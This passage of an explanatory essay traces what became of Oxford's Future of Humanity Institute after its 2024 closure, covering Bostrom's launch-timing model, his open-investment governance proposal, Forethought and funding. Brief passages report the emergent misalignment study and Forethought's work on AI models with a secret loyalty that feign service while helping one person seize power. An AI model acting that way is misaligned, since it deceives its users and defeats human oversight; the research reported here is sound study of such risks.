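The most useful documents would be the faculty's minutes and letters from 2020. If they set out specific conditions for lifting the freeze, such as proper risk assessments or a new manager, and FHI failed to meet them, Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation would be much better supported. If FHI met the conditions and the faculty kept the freeze anyway, or if the faculty never set any, the charge of obstruction would be much stronger. The minutes might also show whether faculty members discussed the quality of FHI's research.

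The most important records for explaining the final decision are the review from before the email controversy and the minutes from late 2023. If the review recommended closing FHI, the email would be largely irrelevant. If it recommended a transfer or a new manager, and the university dropped that plan after January 2023, Torres's view would become more plausible.

Open Philanthropy's correspondence with the university could show what the funder requested when it asked the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, and whether it offered to pay for extra administrators. If Oxford refused such an offer, that would be evidence against the explanation that it simply lacked administrative capacity. Letters between the faculties of Philosophy and Physics could confirm or refute the suspicion of sabotage.

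Oxford is subject to Britain's Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can ask for its records. It may withhold personal data and some internal advice, which could cover much of what its officials wrote about Bostrom. The funder, a private American organisation, has no such duty but could publish its own letters.

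## What continued and what stopped after the closure, 2024–2026

When Oxford closed FHI, it said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the institute's work. Some have done so, but many of the people who did FHI's AI research now work for independent nonprofits or AI companies.

### Where the people went

Bostrom did not look for another university post. He told Ough that he had had enough of academia, and he now prefers shorter projects to books because he thinks advanced AI may arrive soon. On his website, he describes himself as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit, and names no funder. His recent papers include *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), on how long humanity should wait before launching a superintelligent system.

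Toby Ord stayed at Oxford. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* page lists him as a senior researcher at the initiative, which is part of the Oxford Martin School, FHI's original funder. In July 2026, Wiblin (2026) interviewed him for a podcast about 14 mistakes people make when they predict the arrival of human-level AI.

Anders Sandberg moved to Stockholm and joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. The center is part of the Institute for Futures Studies, according to unNatural Selection's podcast interview with him, *Neurotech*. Much as at FHI, his topics there include the very long-term future and unlikely but disastrous risks, according to the institute's *Anders Sandberg* page. Eric Drexler still works on AI strategy and governance.

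FHI's technical safety researchers spread more widely. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Ough reports that he led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who worked on the same method after his time at FHI, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, the month FHI closed.

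Owain Evans founded Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In 2025 he and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Jan Kulveit leads a research group at Charles University in Prague. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he and his co-authors argued that people could lose control of the economy and the state as AI took over their work, even if no AI system seized power.

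Robert Long, who led FHI's programme on digital minds, now runs Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), he and others argued that there was a realistic chance that some AI systems would soon deserve moral consideration, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs that they do.

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers continued at AI Impacts, which grew out of a project she began with Evans and others. She published the 2023 survey a few months before FHI closed.

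| Line of work | People from FHI | Where they went | Funding | Recent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy | Bostrom, Fin Moorhouse | Macrostrategy Research Initiative; Forethought | Not named for Bostrom; private donors and institutions for Forethought | Bostrom's paper on timing, 2026 |
| AI governance | Garfinkel, Ord | GovAI; Oxford Martin School | Coefficient Giving and others for GovAI | GovAI's estimate of bioterrorism risk, 2025 |
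| Forecasting and surveys | Grace, Ord | AI Impacts; Oxford Martin School | Mainly philanthropy for AI Impacts | Ord's interview on AI timelines, 2026 |
| Technical safety | Evans, Leike, Armstrong, Kulveit | Truthful AI; Anthropic; a start-up; Charles University | Companies and philanthropy | Emergent misalignment, 2025 |
| Digital minds | Long, Bostrom | Eleos AI Research; Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Mainly philanthropy for Eleos | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, 2024 |

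Every line of FHI's work is still active somewhere. But several of these researchers left the institute well before it closed in April 2024, and Kulveit left in 2023, so their later work is evidence of how far FHI's research had spread rather than of the closure's effects.

### When to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-controlled superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

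His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has probability x of killing everyone immediately, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years when x is below about 97%.

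The acceptable risk depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

A society can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, if the aim is to maximize the life expectancy of people alive now, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

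Here p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (2.5%) and m₁ (about 0.07%). The table applies the formula to several cases. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 50% risk becomes 45% after one year.

| Risk now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
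|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is about 19% after 9.4 years. Another year of safety work would then reduce it by roughly two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die of other causes during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are equal at that point, so further delay would do more harm than good.

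Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He supposes that very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

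Tests could help to decide when to end the pause. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same, a system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with an 80% risk less than 1% of the time. Such tests would expose a very dangerous system but could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

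The assumed death rate makes the case for speed look stronger than it is. The formula assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would leave the average person 40 years to live. The actual rate is about 0.75% of the world's population, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Most people alive today are young, and most of their deaths will come decades from now. With a death rate of 1%, which is more realistic for the next decade or two, the formula gives a delay of 17 years in the example above instead of nine.

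The conclusion also depends on counting only people who are alive now, a perspective that FHI had studied less. "Astronomical Waste" had favoured caution because it counted future lives too. Readers in the online discussion *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned why the new paper made this narrower perspective central to its argument. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that it was the correct perspective, or the one he would endorse overall.

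Bostrom also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause could come too early, drive research into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. FHI's race model shows why this kind of pause may be short. Bostrom writes that any current lead is only a few months, and a leader that fears its rivals may not pause even that long.

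These qualifications are easy to lose in a summary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under a heading that said superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". The summary mentions that a pause might make sense near the end, but the heading is much closer to a policy recommendation than anything in the paper's conclusion.

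### Who should own it

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people, charities and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalize them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

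In one version, a single American company would lead. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, while shares with more votes would go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. A rival country such as China might own up to 20%. Some of the company's data centres would be abroad, so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

Bostrom thinks this arrangement could survive very rapid change because it relies on property rights, which courts already enforce and societies have long experience with. Powerful people who owned shares would have a reason to defend the system. Foreign governments would have less reason to race if they stood to profit from American success. The arrangement is also close to what already exists, so it would need fewer new agreements than a world AI agency.

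Bostrom argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. If its citizens shared everything equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 1, would be 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's share ownership is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

This is a weak argument for fairness. Both figures are close to the maximum, and they don't show the large difference in who gains. A national project that paid every American equally would help many poor Americans, while open investment would mainly benefit people who are already rich. The richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth, and people without savings couldn't buy shares. Bostrom points out that charities or governments could buy shares for them and that taxes would spread some of the profits.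 Those measures would probably help poor people more than the right to invest would.

The paper continues several of FHI's earlier discussions. In 2014 Bostrom expected a powerful state to nationalize AI projects if it saw a takeoff coming, and he now suggests a way to discourage that. His goals of sharing the benefits and reducing races also appear in FHI's work on policy for superintelligence and on the windfall clause. The clause would give money to people who had invested nothing, but open investment would do so only if somebody bought shares for them.

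Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a different structure based on Intelsat, the international organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A joint project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would end the race between developers, whereas open investment with several companies would not. But it would require governments to agree on a treaty and enforce it while AI was advancing quickly, and Bostrom doubts there will be time.

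### Forethought

Forethought is the closest thing to a successor to FHI's macrostrategy group. Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar began setting it up in mid-2024. MacAskill had been an associate professor at Oxford, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page. Fin Moorhouse came to Forethought from FHI, and Ord is a research affiliate there, according to its *Toby Ord* page.

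In its launch post, Forethought named FHI as an inspiration, along with a team at Open Philanthropy that wrote long reports on AI timelines and related questions. On its *Careers* page, Forethought says its work is similar in style and focus to that of both groups. It also promises researchers a great deal of freedom and says it takes unusual ideas seriously, including nanotechnology and the possibility that people live in a simulation, both of which FHI had studied.

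One of its main papers, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", argues that AI might produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Institutions might not speed up as much. For example, 23 years passed between the first use of nuclear weapons in 1945 and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the discoveries of those 23 years would arrive in a little over two, and a treaty that still took two decades to negotiate would come far too late.

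Making AI systems obey people would not solve this problem. Governments might still have to deal with new weapons, automated armies and demands for rights for digital minds, all within a few years. Dafoe had made a similar point in FHI's 2018 research agenda, which said that catastrophe could still happen in several ways even if technical safety were completely solved.

Forethought has paid particular attention to one of those routes, a small group using AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A ruler who could replace them with obedient AI systems would not need their cooperation. Someone inside an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users but would help one person take control. Forethought is working with AI companies on ways to detect such loyalties.

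Another series of its papers, "Better Futures", questions how much weight to give to survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, its future would achieve only 10% of the maximum possible value. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would bring it to 9%, while doubling the value of that future would bring it to 16%.

This example differs less from FHI's ideas than it may seem to, because a future stuck at 10% of its possible value would count as an existential catastrophe. But Forethought's emphasis is different, because many actions that prevent extinction don't otherwise improve the future. It is also much harder to say which changes made today would still be improving the world in a thousand years.

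A reader named Serhat wrote a detailed criticism of Forethought's appeal for donations, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*. In the paper on whether AI research could speed itself up, the estimated return on research into computer vision ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The model predicts that progress will slow down if the return is below 1 and accelerate if it is above 1. Serhat asked how much confidence anyone could have in a forecast based on such a range, and what findings would persuade Forethought that a major part of its work was wrong.

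The range neither supports a confident forecast of an explosion nor rules one out. A government might sensibly prepare for a dangerous event that has a 30% chance of happening. Serhat's request for a test is harder to meet, because most of Forethought's predictions are about events that have not happened. FHI's macrostrategy work was hard to test for the same reason.

### What remains at Oxford

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does the work at Oxford closest to FHI's research on AI policy. It published *Open problems in frontier AI risk management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report with 29 authors on managing the risks of the most capable models. OxTalks listed seven speakers for the initiative's social event in November 2025, including Ord and the political scientist Robert Trager.

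The Faculty of Philosophy still has an AI research institute, the Institute for Ethics in AI. It opened in 2021 with a donation from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman, according to its *About the Institute* page. It combines philosophy with law, social science and computer science, and its subjects include human rights, health care, the family, and the similarities between human and artificial intelligence. Its stated mission also includes safety and governance.

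The institute takes medical ethics as its model, a field to which philosophers made a major contribution about 40 years ago. Medical ethicists usually study problems that doctors already face, such as who should receive a scarce organ, whereas FHI spent much of its time on technologies that did not yet exist. The two approaches overlap more now that AI systems are in daily use, but a centre that studies current harms might miss risks that have no present example.

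Some Oxford researchers continued to work in FHI's field, as the university had said they would, but Oxford no longer has a large, permanent group free to study almost any question about humanity's future. The Global Priorities Institute, which had some of that freedom, closed in 2025.

### What the closure cost

At FHI's farewell, Ord said that its offspring were alive and well. He added that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation it had been, and that perhaps this was all right.

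The figures support what he said about FHI's offspring. GovAI had 40 staff at the end of 2025. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out plans for the equivalent of 13 to 16 full-time staff in 2026, on a budget of $4.1 million to $5.1 million. Together, the two organisations would employ more people than FHI did at its peak of about 40. They would spend about $16 million a year, roughly four times the annual amount that Open Philanthropy committed to FHI in 2018.

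The closure ended few jobs because the freeze had already reduced FHI to a small group. Its senior members soon found work elsewhere.

Whether something important was lost depends on the type of work. Ough thinks that none of the remaining organisations has produced even half as many philosophical ideas as FHI. This is one journalist's judgement, but their narrower focus is a reason to expect such a difference. GovAI specialises in policy, while Forethought concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI. A researcher who wanted to study infinite ethics one year and AI the next would find fewer employers today.

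Junior researchers have lost more than senior ones, since they can no longer join FHI's two-year scholars' programme. Forethought said at its launch that it would stay small and hire from "the handful of people who have the best records" on hard questions about AI. That is sensible for a small team but does little for people who have no record yet. GovAI trains many more newcomers than FHI did, but for three months at a time and mostly on AI policy.

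Forethought's *Donate* page says many of the organisations that used to study these questions no longer exist, including FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and the Open Philanthropy team. Forethought has an interest in saying this, since it is asking for money to fill the gap. The claim is basically correct, though the Open Philanthropy team merged into another team there rather than disbanding. Ough mentions a proposal for an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley. Sandberg told him the world would benefit from more places like FHI, because groups of clever people who meet every day have often produced important ideas.

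### Dependence on a few funders and on AI companies

Forethought launched with about a year of funding from two wealthy donors. A reader of its announcement asked why it did not name them, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI. Forethought later raised $5.2 million in 12 months from a wider group of people and institutions. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy recommended it to other donors, so their opinions still affected much of the funding available to it.

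FHI had the same problem in its later years, because a university contract gives a researcher only limited protection when one foundation pays most of their salary. Most of FHI's early money, however, came from outside the small group of AI-risk philanthropists, some of it through academic competitions whose judges did not need to share FHI's views.

Forethought's links to AI companies are newer. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who distributes grants for a philanthropic platform, gave money to Forethought in late 2025. He explained that Open Philanthropy could not fund it directly, and he expected Anthropic employees to provide a good deal of money in future. Forethought also advises staff at AI companies and measures its success partly by whether the companies use its ideas.

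This could make its research more useful, since a warning about secret loyalties achieves little if the people who train the models never read it. But an organisation that needs access to AI companies, and perhaps donations from their employees, has a reason to avoid recommendations that would badly hurt those companies, such as a long ban on training new models. Forethought's work on coups suggests that the organisation has not avoided uncomfortable subjects, since the leaders of AI companies are among the people who might misuse their systems.

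Bostrom thanks ten people for comments on his paper about timing. At least four had worked at FHI, and two others founded Forethought. They know the subject well but share many assumptions, and a reviewer from medicine or demography would have been more likely to question the death rate in his model. FHI's seminars had similar limits, but its journal papers had to satisfy outside reviewers, whereas Forethought mostly publishes reports on its own website.

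### Critics who do not want the work to continue

Some critics do not count the survival of FHI's ideas as a success. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*, published a week after the closure, called longtermism, effective altruism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism "pernicious ideologies, especially when combined with AI". It described FHI's end as good news for humanity. The article was written by a longtime opponent of Bostrom's views on genetic enhancement, who saw his old email as part of the same outlook.

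This criticism is strongest against FHI's early work on enhancement and any view that treats some people's lives as less valuable. It is much less relevant to whether an outside inspector should test an AI model before release. Someone can reject transhumanism completely and still support GovAI's work on safety standards. But the critics have a point about priorities, because longtermist arguments influenced which dangers received money and attention.

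Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, told Ough that some of the institute's work might have made global risk harder to understand and act on. She objected to the way the institute divided existential risk into separate subjects such as AI, biology and climate change. She thought researchers should study the people and institutions that create many of these dangers at once.

Factory farming is one cause this approach might find. It makes new diseases more likely to spread from animals to people, and everyone bears that risk while a few companies take the profits. A researcher who studied only masks and vaccines would miss it. According to Ough, people at FHI usually replied that looking for such causes is reasonable but that a small institute could not expect quick results from it. That reply is fair for a team of 40, but less convincing for a field that now has several organisations, some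 of which could study these causes.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks AI is developing into many systems rather than the single all-powerful one in Bostrom's best-known examples. He said it was a little harsh to call the forecast a mistake, since little useful AI existed when Bostrom made it. He also praised FHI for supporting its public statements with serious research. Much of the work since then, including Bostrom's paper on open investment, allows for several competing developers.

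The most serious charge is that FHI helped start the race it warned about. Ough suggests that Sam Altman might have paid less attention to the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Altman praised *Superintelligence* in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI later that year. But DeepMind was already pursuing AGI in 2010, four years before the book, and larger computers and better algorithms would have attracted investors anyway. FHI may have brought some people into the race sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner.

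Even if true, the charge does not by itself justify stopping the remaining research. The companies now have their own reasons to build more capable systems and would continue without that research. Closing GovAI or Forethought would leave fewer people to question the companies' plans. The charge is a better reason for researchers to be careful about what they publish next, especially when they describe how much power or wealth the winner of a race would gain.
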